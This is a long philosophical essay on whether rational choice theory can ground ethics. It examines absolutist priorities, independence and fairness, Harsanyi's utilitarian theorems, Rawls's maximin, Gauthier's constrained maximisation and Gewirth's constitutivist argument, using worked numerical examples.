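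The utilities can also depend on who acts. If Ruth refuses to lie even to prevent two lies by her colleagues, she can give her own lies a large negative utility and theirs none. Another nurse with the same theory would have a different utility function, in which only her own lies counted.

The resulting rule is strict but not absolute. With these numbers, if each life saved counts +1, the rescuer should knowingly kill an innocent person to save 201 others. The numbers also leave out some of the moral explanation. Ruth refuses to lie because she owes the patient the truth, not because she wants to minimize the number of lies she tells. Colyvan and colleagues also raise this worry, and conclude that decision theory isn't exclusively consequentialist but may not be ethically neutral.

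An absolutist who makes the penalty infinite can no longer distinguish large risks of killing from small ones, as Martin Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A doctor can choose between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease, but their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death has infinite negative utility, so does any chance of one. All three drugs then have the same expected utility, and the doctor could give any of them.

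A better method, which Smith takes from Chad Lee-Stronach, is to give each outcome several utilities, one for each kind of value. For example, one utility could measure deaths and another headaches. The doctor compares options by expected deaths and considers headaches only to break ties, so she has to choose the safest drug. These preferences satisfy every axiom except continuity, but they still rule out a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, because driving carries some risk of killing someone.

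An absolutist can permit the drive by ignoring risks that are small enough. But small risks add up. A million independent risks of one in a million give a 63% chance that at least one of the disasters happens. So Smith proposes measuring these risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. Abnormality doesn't accumulate in the same way. If a fatal crash would be a freak event on each of two careful drives, a fatal crash on at least one of them would still be a freak event. Oddly, though, it seems an absolutist who accepts this proposal couldn't ignore the risk from a machine that will kill someone if one particular ticket wins a lottery with a billion tickets. The death is extremely improbable, but there would be nothing abnormal about that ticket winning. Smith shows that the familiar objections to absolute priorities rely on assumptions about utility and risk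 that an absolutist can refuse, though he doesn't try to prove that any absolute priority is correct.

### Tossing a coin for a single dose

Independence threatens views that evaluate a gamble as a whole instead of outcome by outcome. A health minister might prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 300, because she wants to avoid saving nobody. She might also prefer a one-in-three chance of saving 300 to a two-in-three chance of saving 100, since she may save nobody either way. But the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of failure added to each option, so by independence she should rank both pairs the same way.

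Fairness produces a more troubling conflict. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind against John Harsanyi's attempt to derive a form of utilitarianism from the axioms. Suppose a nurse has one dose of a drug, and two patients, Clara and David, need it equally. She is indifferent between giving it to Clara and giving it to David, but she would rather toss a coin than choose either patient directly. If the two outcomes have the same utility, the toss has that utility too, because its utility is the average of theirs. So no utility function over these outcomes can represent her preference.

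More strangely, the axiom itself implies that the nurse should prefer the unequal chances she wanted to avoid. She prefers a fair coin toss to giving David the dose outright. In the original toss, David gets the dose if the coin lands tails, so by independence she should also prefer to replace that outcome with another fair toss. Clara would then have a 75% chance of getting the dose and David 25%.

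Gustafsson's money pump for independence also applies here. Before tossing the coin, the nurse knows that if David wins, someone will offer her a second toss. Since she prefers a toss to giving David the dose, she expects to accept. So she pays £10 beforehand to cancel the offer, although she could have had the same fair toss for free by declining the second toss.

But surely she would decline it, because tossing again after David has won a fair draw would cheat him. This suggests the description of the case left out something she cares about. "David gets it after a fair draw" and "David gets it because the nurse picked him" are different outcomes. She could give the first a utility of 10 and the second 8, and do the same for Clara. The toss then has an expected utility of 10, while choosing a recipient herself has 8. Her preference for the toss satisfies independence, and she no longer has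 any reason to pay the £10.

### How much redescription to allow

Almost anyone can use the same device to avoid a charge of inconsistency. The philosopher John Broome imagined Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is visiting Rome. Staying at home therefore counts as two outcomes, so he has four to rank instead of three, and there is no cycle. Nadia could likewise distinguish treating group A instead of B from treating group A instead of C. If people may always divide outcomes more finely, then no pattern of choices violates transitivity, and the axioms exclude nothing.

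So some redescriptions of outcomes have to be barred. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) explains two ways Broome proposed to do this. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes when no difference justifies a preference. Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, even when they are consistent with all the person's other preferences, which a follower of Hume can't accept. In *Can a Humean be Moderate?* (1993), Broome concluded that the view that reason demands only consistency is not a stable position. A Humean has to allow any pattern of practical preferences or give up being a Humean.

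James Dreier tried to solve this problem using only what the person herself cares about. He would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. Nobody could actually offer Maurice that choice, but if he would stay at home, then he does care about the distinction he drew. If he wouldn't, or had never noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational. Mamou objects that someone could have the same cycle for different reasons. Mauricette prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, and home to Rome because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would still choose mountaineering over home in Dreier's test, so she fails it, yet she seems no less rational than Maurice.

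One could repair the test by asking Mauricette about homesickness instead of cowardice, though Mamou thinks that checking every such distinction would demand too much of people. But even a repaired test would do little to rule out ethical theories. Nadia might fail it if she admits that she doesn't care which group she turned down, but someone who sincerely thinks this matters would not. A defender of Nadia's view can also add to the theory that it matters which group she turned down.

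Mamou answers that decision theory starts from a description that is supposed to include everything relevant to the person, and doesn't cover how to choose that description. On this view, Broome hasn't refuted the Humean, because his dilemma arises before decision theory applies. Mamou leaves open whether a similar objection succeeds at that earlier stage. But using the axioms against an ethical theory depends on how that stage is settled. For example, whether the nurse with the single dose is inconsistent depends on whether a fair draw may count as part of the outcome.

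Gustafsson accepts one of Broome's restrictions, treating outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This lets him reject the preferences of the person who cares about sticking to plans for its own sake. In the nurse's case, his principle gives no verdict until we decide whether it is rational to care about fair draws. A utilitarian like Anna might say that only the patients' welfare matters, not the draw. Ruth might answer that David has a claim to an equal chance. Both can accept all four axioms, which don't determine which differences between outcomes are worth caring about.

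## Harsanyi's and Gauthier's derivations of ethics from rational choice

The consistency axioms might still have moral implications if people had to make a special kind of choice. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi considered what a rational person would choose if she didn't know who she was going to be, and arrived at utilitarianism. In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier derived a morality of fair bargains from what people would agree to when they know exactly who they are. If either derivation works without a moral premise, then Edgar, the egoist who spent his winnings on a holiday, must accept its conclusion simply because he is rational.

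### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, point out that Harsanyi sketched his impartial observer argument in a few lines of a 1953 paper. He returned to it in 1955. For Harsanyi, someone who favours a tax cut because it will make her richer is expressing a preference, not a moral judgement. To find out what she would favour impartially, she should imagine that she has an equal chance of taking anyone's place in the society she chooses, along with that person's tastes. If she hates opera and the man whose place she takes loves it, she should value his season ticket as he does.

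Suppose a society of two people can adopt one of two tax systems. Under system A, each person has a utility of 10. Under system B, one has 30 and the other has 6. The observer has a 50% chance of being either person, so her expected utility is 10 under A and 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 6 = 18 under B, and she chooses B. Because she always has an equal chance of being each person, she always prefers the society with the higher average utility. If the number of people is fixed, that society also has the higher total utility.

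Only part of this argument comes from decision theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, identify two further principles. The first is that an option is morally better exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer with an equal chance of being anyone would prefer it. The second, the principle of acceptance, is that an option is better for a particular person exactly when the observer would prefer it if she were certain to take his place. They defend the first as an expression of impartiality and the second as a form of respect for each person's perspective. Both are plausible, but neither is required for consistency, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) call the principle of acceptance "ethically loaded".

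Edgar can therefore accept the calculation and reject the conclusion. Suppose he knows that he will be the person with 6 under system B. He can agree that he would choose B if he didn't know this, and still consistently vote for A, because he faces no gamble in the real vote. Anyone who criticises him has to say that he should vote as if he didn't know who he was, which is a moral demand.

### From consistent preferences to a weighted sum

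Harsanyi's other argument, the aggregation theorem, does without imaginary ignorance. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, made three assumptions. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the consistency axioms, society's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. It follows that a weighted sum of personal utilities represents society's ranking:

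W = a₁ × U₁ + a₂ × U₂ + …

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the weight it receives, and so on.

A small example, adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, shows where the sum comes from. A town is deciding what to build for two residents, Vera and Omar. Vera's utility is 1 for a tennis court, 0.6 for a library and 0 for nothing. Omar's is 1 for a workshop, 0.5 for a garden and 0 for nothing. Neither cares what the other gets. Let the town's utility be 0 if it builds nothing and 1 if it builds both the tennis court and the workshop. What is its utility if it builds the library and the garden?

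Suppose the town can toss a coin in one of two ways. In the joint toss, it builds both the library and the garden on heads and nothing on tails. In the separate toss, it builds only the library on heads and only the garden on tails. Either way, Vera has a 50% chance of her library and Omar has a 50% chance of his garden. Vera and Omar are both indifferent between the tosses, so the town must be too. The town's expected utility is half its utility for building both in the joint toss, and half its utility for the library alone plus half its utility for the garden alone in the separate toss. So its utility for building both must equal the sum of its utilities for each alone.

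Vera is indifferent between the library alone and a 60% chance of the tennis court alone, and Omar gets nothing in either case. The town must therefore be indifferent too, so the library alone is worth 60% as much to it as the tennis court alone. By the same reasoning, the garden alone is worth 50% as much as the workshop alone. If the town's utility is 0.4 for the tennis court alone, it must be 0.6 for the workshop alone, because the two must add up to 1. The library and the garden together then have a utility of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. The town's utilities for the tennis court alone and the workshop alone, 0.4 and 0.6, are the weights on Vera's and Omar's utilities.

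An egalitarian would also object to the comparison of the two tosses. The joint toss guarantees that Vera and Omar do equally well, or nearly so, by their own lights, whereas the separate toss guarantees that one gets something and the other nothing. Someone who thinks that inequality is bad in itself may prefer the joint toss even though neither resident does. Greaves (2016) mentions this in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* as a principled reason to reject the condition. Ruth would reject it too, because if two ways of treating a patient were equally good for everyone but only one involved a lie, she would not be indifferent between them.

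Ruth and the egalitarian can hold their views without violating a consistency axiom. (The nurse who wanted to toss a coin for the single dose objected to independence instead.) The condition excludes their views because it makes society's ranking depend only on how the options rank for individuals. Harsanyi intended this because he wanted to keep the supposed interests of the state and impersonal cultural values out of ethics, which is itself a moral position.

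People can also agree for bad reasons. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is sure that he will win. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about the facts. This is a good reason to reject a general rule of following unanimous preferences, but it doesn't affect cases like Vera and Omar's, where everyone agrees on the probabilities.

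Even someone who accepts the condition doesn't have to be a utilitarian. We can treat Edgar's, Anna's and Malcolm's rankings of the holiday, the neighbour's operation and the vandalism as proposals for how society should rank those options. If each affected person's utility equals his welfare, Edgar's ranking gives the winner's utility a weight of 1 and the neighbour's a weight of 0. Anna's gives both a weight of 1, and Malcolm's gives the winner's a weight of 0 and the neighbour's a weight of −1. All three rankings satisfy the axioms, and all three rank two options equally whenever both affected people are indifferent between them. The 1955 theorem therefore applies to the egoist and the sadist as well as to the utilitarian.

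Gustafsson and Kowalczyk confirm that the weights in the original theorem need not be positive. They use a stronger condition, that an option is better if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. This condition rules out Edgar's ranking, which is indifferent to a free cure for the neighbour, and Malcolm's, which opposes the cure. But it requires that an improvement in anyone's life count in favour of an option, and Edgar has no reason to accept that unless he already cares about other people.

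### Why the weights need not be equal

Positive weights can still differ, as Vera's 0.4 and Omar's 0.6 do. This doesn't show that the town cares less about Vera, because the units of their utility scales are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Vera's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten would leave the town's ranking unchanged. For the same reason, choosing units that make both weights 1 wouldn't show that the town treats them equally.

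Equal treatment requires a way of comparing one person's welfare with another's and a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it the principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Suppose it is as good for Vera to be at a high level and Omar at a low one as the reverse. With the weights built into the units, this means that

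U_Vera(high) + U_Omar(low) = U_Vera(low) + U_Omar(high).

Rearranging gives U_Vera(high) − U_Vera(low) = U_Omar(high) − U_Omar(low). Moving Vera from the low level to the high one therefore adds as much to the total as moving Omar does. If this holds for every pair of levels, the same utility function can be used for both people.

Harsanyi thought a rational and impartial person must act as if she compared different people's utilities, just as a rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when she has too little evidence to do so objectively. Impartiality matters here because without it, a person could give people's utilities any weights she liked.

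### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, whereas the theorem concerns utilities, which come from rankings of gambles. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the outcome with the most total utility might not have the most total welfare, and John Weymark later developed the objection formally. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of her welfare. Two people with welfare levels of 16 and 0 have a total welfare of 16 and a total utility of 4. If they have 7 each, their total welfare is only 14, but their total utility is about 5.3. A society that maximises total utility would therefore choose 7 each. It satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions, but it follows prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

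According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem does establish a link between inequality and risk. With square-root utilities, a certain welfare level of 7 is better for a person than a coin toss between 16 and 0, even though the toss's expected welfare is 8. Likewise, 7 for each of two people is better than 16 for one and 0 for the other. To get utilitarianism, one has to add Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. As Broome pointed out, this looks implausible, because it implies that a coin toss between doubling one's welfare and losing all of it is just as good as keeping what one has.

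Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis. Given impartiality, everyone's utility must depend on welfare in the same way, so there must be one correct attitude to risk for everybody. Risk neutrality seems the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. This gives the hypothesis only weak support. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the uniformity incredible, and one could equally take it as a reason to doubt the premises that lead to it.

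Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that Sen's criticism treats expected utility theory as purely ordinal, whereas utilitarianism needs numbers that measure amounts. The theory guarantees that *some* numbers represent a person's ranking of gambles as averages, but other numbers represent the same ranking in other ways. For example, if two people's expected utilities are 2 and 3, we can replace them with 2² = 4 and 2³ = 8. Doing this for every gamble preserves each person's ranking. Ranking gambles for society by the sum of the old numbers is then the same as ranking them by the product of the new ones, since 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 × 8 = 32 = 2⁵. The preferences alone don't show that the sum is the real measure and the product an artefact. Broome and Mathias Risse appealed to the special role of averages in the theory. Weymark grants that he and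 Sen had ignored this feature, but doesn't think it meets the objection.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was ever an independent measure of welfare that his utilities could fail to match. She uses an analogy, also used by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in which warehouse workers can tell which of two boxes is bigger by checking which fits through the door. But if someone says that one box is "twice the size" of the other, she could mean its height, the area of its face or its volume. Greaves thinks that "welfare" was similarly indeterminate in the writings of the early utilitarians. They could rank lives without having settled what made one difference in welfare twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed using gambles to settle this, and then showed that utilitarianism in this sense follows from his other assumptions. On this view, Sen and Weymark's disagreement with him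 is about what "welfare" means.

One could also settle it by asking how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, or by counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. Each method has its own assumptions. Counting years, for instance, assumes that welfare simply adds up over a lifetime.

Greaves may be right about the word "welfare", but a substantive question remains. Suppose the levels in the example are years of healthy life, so that a hospital can give two patients 7 more years each, or one patient 16 and the other none. These options are clear whatever "welfare" means. Harsanyi's assumptions imply that the choice should depend on how cautiously it makes sense to gamble with years of one's own life. Someone could reasonably deny this, because the patient who gets nothing may never have had a chance of getting more, unlike a person who gambles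 and loses.

### Rawls and the worst position

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used a device much like Harsanyi's observer but reached a different ethics. In his original position, people choose the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, talents or sex, or even what they will value in life. Rawls argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in by following maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Of the two tax systems, maximin favours A, where the worst-off person has 10, over B, where she has 6.

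Much of the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls concerns what the people behind the veil know. Harsanyi gives his observer an equal chance of being anyone, while Rawls gives the people in the original position no probabilities, so they can't calculate an average. Rawls adds that they would care little about gains above a secure minimum and that some alternatives could have intolerable outcomes for them.

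Caution alone doesn't require maximin. If the numbers in the two tax systems are levels of welfare, an observer whose utility is the square root of welfare still prefers B, since √30 + √6 is about 7.9 and √10 + √10 is about 6.3. If her utility is −1 divided by welfare, she is indifferent, because −1/10 − 1/10 and −1/30 − 1/6 both equal −0.2. A more cautious observer prefers A. So someone can agree with Rawls about this case and satisfy all four axioms.

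Maximin is more extreme. It ranks levels of 10 and 10 above levels of 1,000 and 9.9, and would do so however large the gain and however small the loss. Someone who followed it in ordinary gambles would violate continuity, since she would treat any chance of the worst outcome, however slight, as a certainty. Harsanyi objected that such a person could never cross a road. Rawls replied that he intended maximin for choosing the basic structure of society, not for everyday decisions. This answers the road example, but his defence of maximin then depends on his claim that the stakes and the lack of probabilities make that choice special.

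Rawls accepted that the original position was not morally neutral. He designed it to express ideas about fairness, such as the idea that nobody deserves a better life because of the class she was born into. If the choice between assuming equal chances of being each person and assuming no chances also rests on such ideas, then the theory of rational choice can only work out what follows from them, and can't give Edgar a reason to step behind either veil.

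### Agreements between people who know who they are

Gauthier's theory is more ambitious, because it is supposed to persuade Edgar as he is. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) starts with people who each want to maximise their own utility and who know their own talents, tastes and possessions. They may care about others, but the theory doesn't assume that they do. Gauthier argues that they would still do best to accept constraints on how they pursue their ends, and that these constraints amount to a large part of morality.

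The argument depends on situations in which everyone loses if everyone maximises. Suppose Edgar and another farmer agree to keep their goats off a shared pasture so that the grass can recover. Each would gain by secretly letting his own goats graze, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, the pasture is ruined. The table gives Edgar's utility in each case, and the other farmer's utilities are the same with the roles reversed.

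| | Other farmer keeps the agreement | Other farmer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Edgar keeps the agreement | 2/3 | 0 |
| Edgar cheats | 1 | 1/3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Edgar does better by cheating in either column, but each farmer gets 2/3 if both keep the agreement and only 1/3 if both cheat. Making the agreement was clearly rational for them. Gauthier asks whether keeping it is also rational, a question Thomas Hobbes had attributed to a character he called the Foole.

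Gauthier distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever gives him the most utility, even if that means cheating. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people he expects to keep them too, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser to avoid being exploited.

Straightforward maximisers would do better if nobody could tell the two kinds of people apart, but constrained maximisers would do better if everyone always could, since only they would find partners who kept their agreements. Gauthier assumes that people can often judge what others are like but make mistakes, a condition he calls translucency. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, sets out Gauthier's argument that trustworthy people are more likely to seem trustworthy, and that those who seem trustworthy get more chances to co-operate.

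### When a disposition to co-operate pays

How good people have to be at judging one another depends on the payoffs and on the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, r. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and co-operate when they meet. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one is fooled and exploited. In all other cases both people cheat and get 1/3.

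A constrained maximiser starts from 1/3. Mutual co-operation adds 1/3 to that, and being exploited costs him 1/3. A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3, and gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone. Their expected utilities are therefore

Constrained: 1/3 + r × p × 1/3 − (1 − r) × q × 1/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + r × q × 2/3

If half the population are constrained maximisers, these become 1/3 + p/6 − q/6 and 1/3 + q/3. The constrained maximiser does better when p/6 is greater than q/2, so p has to be more than three times q. For example, if constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and are exploited in 20% of their meetings with cheats, they can expect about 0.43 and the cheats 0.40. If they recognise each other only half the time, they can expect about 0.38, which is less than the cheats' 0.40.

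For other populations, p divided by q must be greater than 1 + 1/r. If nine people in ten are constrained maximisers, a ratio slightly above 2.1 is enough. If only one in ten is, the ratio must be greater than 11. Gauthier's argument is therefore much stronger in a society where most people already keep their agreements than in one where few do. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, makes the related criticism that the reasoning fits one person entering a population whose members follow fixed rules. He adds that if two rational people are both choosing their dispositions, they will both choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

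The condition also assumes that everyone is equally easy to read. Suppose Edgar lies well enough to exploit half of the constrained maximisers he meets. In the society where half the people are constrained and the usual rates are 80% and 20%, he could expect 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.5 if he remained a cheat, compared with 0.43 if he reformed. Gauthier's argument therefore gives Edgar no reason to reform, though it does give one to people who are worse at lying.

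### Whether each co-operative act is rational

Suppose Edgar is easy to read and has become a constrained maximiser. The other farmer has kept his goats at home all summer, and on the last night Edgar can let his own goats graze without anyone finding out. His disposition has already earned him the other farmer's co-operation. Is it still rational to keep the agreement?

Parfit had already raised doubts about this kind of argument, and Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) compares the two philosophers' views. One of Parfit's examples, which came from the economist Thomas Schelling, shows that a disposition can be useful because it makes you act irrationally. You are about to face a robber who will threaten you only if he thinks you can respond rationally. You have a drug that makes people behave randomly for a short time. It is rational to take the drug, because it makes his threats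 useless, but that doesn't make your random behavior rational.

Gauthier can accept this verdict. According to Darwall, Gauthier's claim is only about dispositions to follow a principle of choice, and someone who has taken the drug isn't following any principle. Gauthier also sets aside people whose reasoning is defective. Someone prone to wishful thinking may do well to follow a pessimistic rule, but this doesn't make the rule correct. Gauthier maintains that if it is rational for a *fully rational* person to be disposed to choose in a certain way, then the choices themselves are rational. On this principle, keeping the agreement on the last night would be rational.

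Gauthier still needs a reason to believe the principle. Parfit pointed out that the usual theory, on which rational acts maximise utility, can't support a rival theory by recommending that people adopt it. If the usual theory is true, the rival is false, however useful it is to believe. If the usual theory is false, its recommendation carries no weight. Darwall thinks Gauthier can avoid this dilemma by making dispositions fundamental. On that interpretation, a disposition is rational if it maximises utility, and an act is rational only because a person with a rational disposition would choose it.

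Darwall then finds a tension in this position, because if Gauthier judges dispositions by how much utility they produce, it is hard to see why he shouldn't judge acts directly by the same standard. Kantians can give a reason for treating the two differently, because they describe the ideal rational person without referring to any result she is supposed to achieve, but Gauthier can't, because his ideal person is rational only insofar as her dispositions promote her utility. This seems to me the most damaging point about the last night at the pasture, since the same end that justified Edgar's disposition now counts in favour of letting the goats out.

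Edgar might come to care about keeping his word. Darwall notes that a strong enough preference for keeping agreements would also win other people's trust, and that keeping them would then maximise utility in the ordinary sense. This would remove the problem by changing Edgar's ends. The theory would then explain why it can be useful to acquire a moral end, which is a much weaker conclusion than that rationality requires people to act morally whatever their ends are.

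### Fair shares and the starting point

Constrained maximisers keep only fair agreements, so Gauthier needs an account of fairness. His rule is minimax relative concession. Each person first claims the most he could get from co-operation without leaving anyone else worse off than at the starting point. Since they can't all have what they claim, each has to concede something. His relative concession is the part of his possible gain that he gives up:

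(claim − share) / (claim − starting point)

The bargainers should make the largest relative concession as small as possible. If Edgar could gain up to 60 from a joint project and his partner up to 30, with a constant trade-off between their gains, Edgar should gain 30 and his partner 15, so that each gives up half.

The result depends heavily on where the bargaining starts, as it does in John Nash's rival theory. Suppose that Edgar and Gail would each harvest 100 sacks of grain if they never interacted, and that each sack is worth one unit of utility. Edgar steals 60 sacks from Gail, which leaves him with 160 and her with 40. If they worked together, they could harvest 300. If bargaining starts after the theft, Edgar can claim 260 and Gail 140, and minimax relative concession gives him 210 and her 90. If it starts from 100 each, they can each claim 200 and they each get 150.

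Gauthier excludes the theft with a proviso adapted from John Locke. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, quotes it as prohibiting "worsening the situation of others" except where that is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. Because making someone worse off is different from failing to make her better off, the proviso forbids Edgar to take Gail's grain but allows him to leave her hungry after a bad harvest he had nothing to do with.

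Disregarding Edgar's thefts looks like a moral premise, since it is unclear why he should agree to it when he would get 210 sacks if they counted and only 150 if they didn't. Gauthier answers that people who accept any deal better than nothing invite others to demand unfair terms. It is therefore rational to refuse unfair deals, and once everyone does, nobody gains by proposing them.

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman replied that refusing unfair deals is itself a sacrifice. Each person benefits when others refuse them, because this discourages greedy people, but she loses business by refusing them herself. In Koons's illustration, two people who both insist on fair terms get 2 each, and two who accept any profitable terms get 1 each. But if only one insists, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so the argument for fairness faces the same problem it was supposed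 to solve.

Koons repairs the argument by making people stricter. They refuse to deal with the greedy, with anyone who deals with the greedy, with anyone who deals with those people, and so on. The payoffs are then 3 each if both people are strict and 2 each if neither is. If only one is strict, that person gets 0 and the other gets 1. Whether both are strict or neither is, neither gains by changing alone, but both prefer that both be strict. Koons points out, however, that there are infinitely many such dispositions, one for each conception of fairness. People have to co-ordinate on one of them, and he uses this to criticise Gauthier's choice of starting point.

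If all the farmers around Edgar insisted on a division that took past thefts into account, and shunned anyone who accepted a different one, Gail might do best to accept it. Instrumental rationality explains why people need some shared standard, but the preference for a standard that disregards theft seems to come from the moral belief that Edgar had no right to the grain.

### People with nothing to offer

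A morality of mutual advantage covers only those from whom others have something to gain. Animals can't make agreements, and some people are too severely disabled from birth to contribute to joint projects. Gauthier accepted that they fall outside the morality he was defending. The theory also fails to restrain Malcolm, who only wants other people to be worse off. If his neighbour is an egoist, anything that benefits one of them harms the other, so no agreement could benefit both.

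The exclusion is narrower than it first appears. Anna and Ruth's dying patient has nothing left to trade, but healthy people have reason to agree now on how nurses should treat the dying, since any of them may one day be in his position. Parents can also insist on protection for their children. But a person who was never able to contribute gets protection only if someone with bargaining power happens to care about her. Most people think it would be wrong to torture her even if nobody cared about her.

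The theory may also provide the wrong kind of reason. Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that instrumental justifications always depend on the ends people happen to have. If stealing from Gail is a mistake only because it makes Edgar a less attractive partner, then criticising the theft means calling him imprudent, which is not a moral judgement. A defender of Gauthier can answer that an argument addressed to an egoist has to mention what the egoist will lose, and that people who care about Gail can still leave her grain alone for her sake. This reply is fair, but it limits what the argument can achieve. At most, the argument gives Edgar a reason to keep agreements with people who can often spot a cheat and have something he wants. It gives him no reason to pay for his neighbour's operation unless he can expect something in return.

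## Deriving ethics from the nature of agency

Gauthier's argument appeals to what Edgar can gain from other people, whereas constitutivists start from the fact that he acts, which he can't so easily give up. They argue that certain norms bind everyone who acts, because accepting those norms is part of being an agent, someone who can do things for reasons. If the norms include moral ones, Edgar accepted some morality when he booked his holiday, because booking it was an action. Ferrero (2009) explains in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that this strategy depends on showing both that the norms follow from what agency is and that we can't avoid being agents.

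### Checkmate and the aim of action

The usual illustration is chess. According to *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015), you are playing chess only if you are trying to checkmate your opponent, and the correct move is the one most likely to achieve that. A child who arranges the pieces in a pretty pattern isn't playing, so her moves can't be bad chess moves. But a beginner who blunders away his queen is playing, because he still wants to win, and we can criticise his move for working against that aim. Constitutivists hope to criticise Malcolm in the same way, by showing that because he acts, he must have whatever aim all agents have, and that his cruelty works against it.

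But the aim of action is much less clear. Korsgaard thinks that in acting we make ourselves into unified persons, while David Velleman thinks that we aim to do what is intelligible to us. Even the aim of chess is less obvious than it looks, since someone who needs only a draw to win a tournament may play for one, and she is surely still playing chess.

A more serious difference is that people can stop playing chess. If the building is about to collapse, advancing the rook may be the correct move in the game, but the player should leave. The norms of chess give her reasons only if she has a reason to play. Constitutivists need the norms of agency to bind people whether or not they have a reason to be agents.

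### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth set out one of the best-known arguments of this kind in his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). Simplifying the summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, we can put it in the first person:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I couldn't successfully pursue my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
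3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
4. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Everyone else who is an agent has the same reason, so I must accept that all agents have this right.

"Good" in the first step means worth pursuing, not morally good. Edgar regards his holiday as good in this sense. Well-being includes life, health and the other things people need to act.

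The step from "mine" to "yours" comes last, but the third step is already doubtful. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a teaching handout, sets out a defence of the third step by contradiction. Suppose Edgar denies that other people ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone. Then he accepts that they may take these things away, and therefore that it is permissible for him not to have them, which contradicts his earlier claim that he must have them.

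These claims contradict each other only if "must" and "permissible" refer to the same standard. A goalkeeper must stop the ball if her team is to win, but she can accept that the striker is permitted to shoot. Similarly, Edgar must have his freedom if he is to get what he wants, but it doesn't follow that taking it away is wrong.

Replying to critics, Gewirth explained that the rights in the third step are only prudential, because Edgar bases them on what he needs for his own purposes. They become moral through a later step. This makes the third step easier to accept, but it weakens the fifth. If Edgar's claim rests on his own needs, consistency requires him to admit that Gail, whose grain he stole, can make the same claim based on hers. He can admit this and go on stealing, because her needs aren't among his purposes. The fifth step would work if Edgar had claimed that his needs give *everyone*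 a reason to leave him alone. But an egoist doesn't have to believe that. He can want people to leave him alone, and lock his door to keep them out, without thinking his needs give them a reason to stay away.

*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* defends Gewirth by giving prudence a larger role. A prudent person wants to succeed in her actions generally, not only as a book collector or a carpenter. She therefore identifies with the role of an agent as such, and this is supposed to give her reason to recognise the rights of everyone else in that role. But she can want to succeed in all her own actions, and plan for any purpose she might come to have, without caring whether others succeed in theirs.

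Another criticism, made in *Reason and Morality: A Critique of Alan Gewirth's Argument for an Egalitarian Morality*, is that Gewirth hasn't shown that agency is the only possible basis for Edgar's claim. If people could base their claims on something narrower, such as superior intelligence, consistency would lead to unequal rights. Gewirth can answer that a clever person would still need freedom if she were less clever, and would still have to claim it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks intelligence gives her special rights, but it doesn't help with Edgar, who doesn't need to think that anything about him gives other people a reason to respect his freedom.

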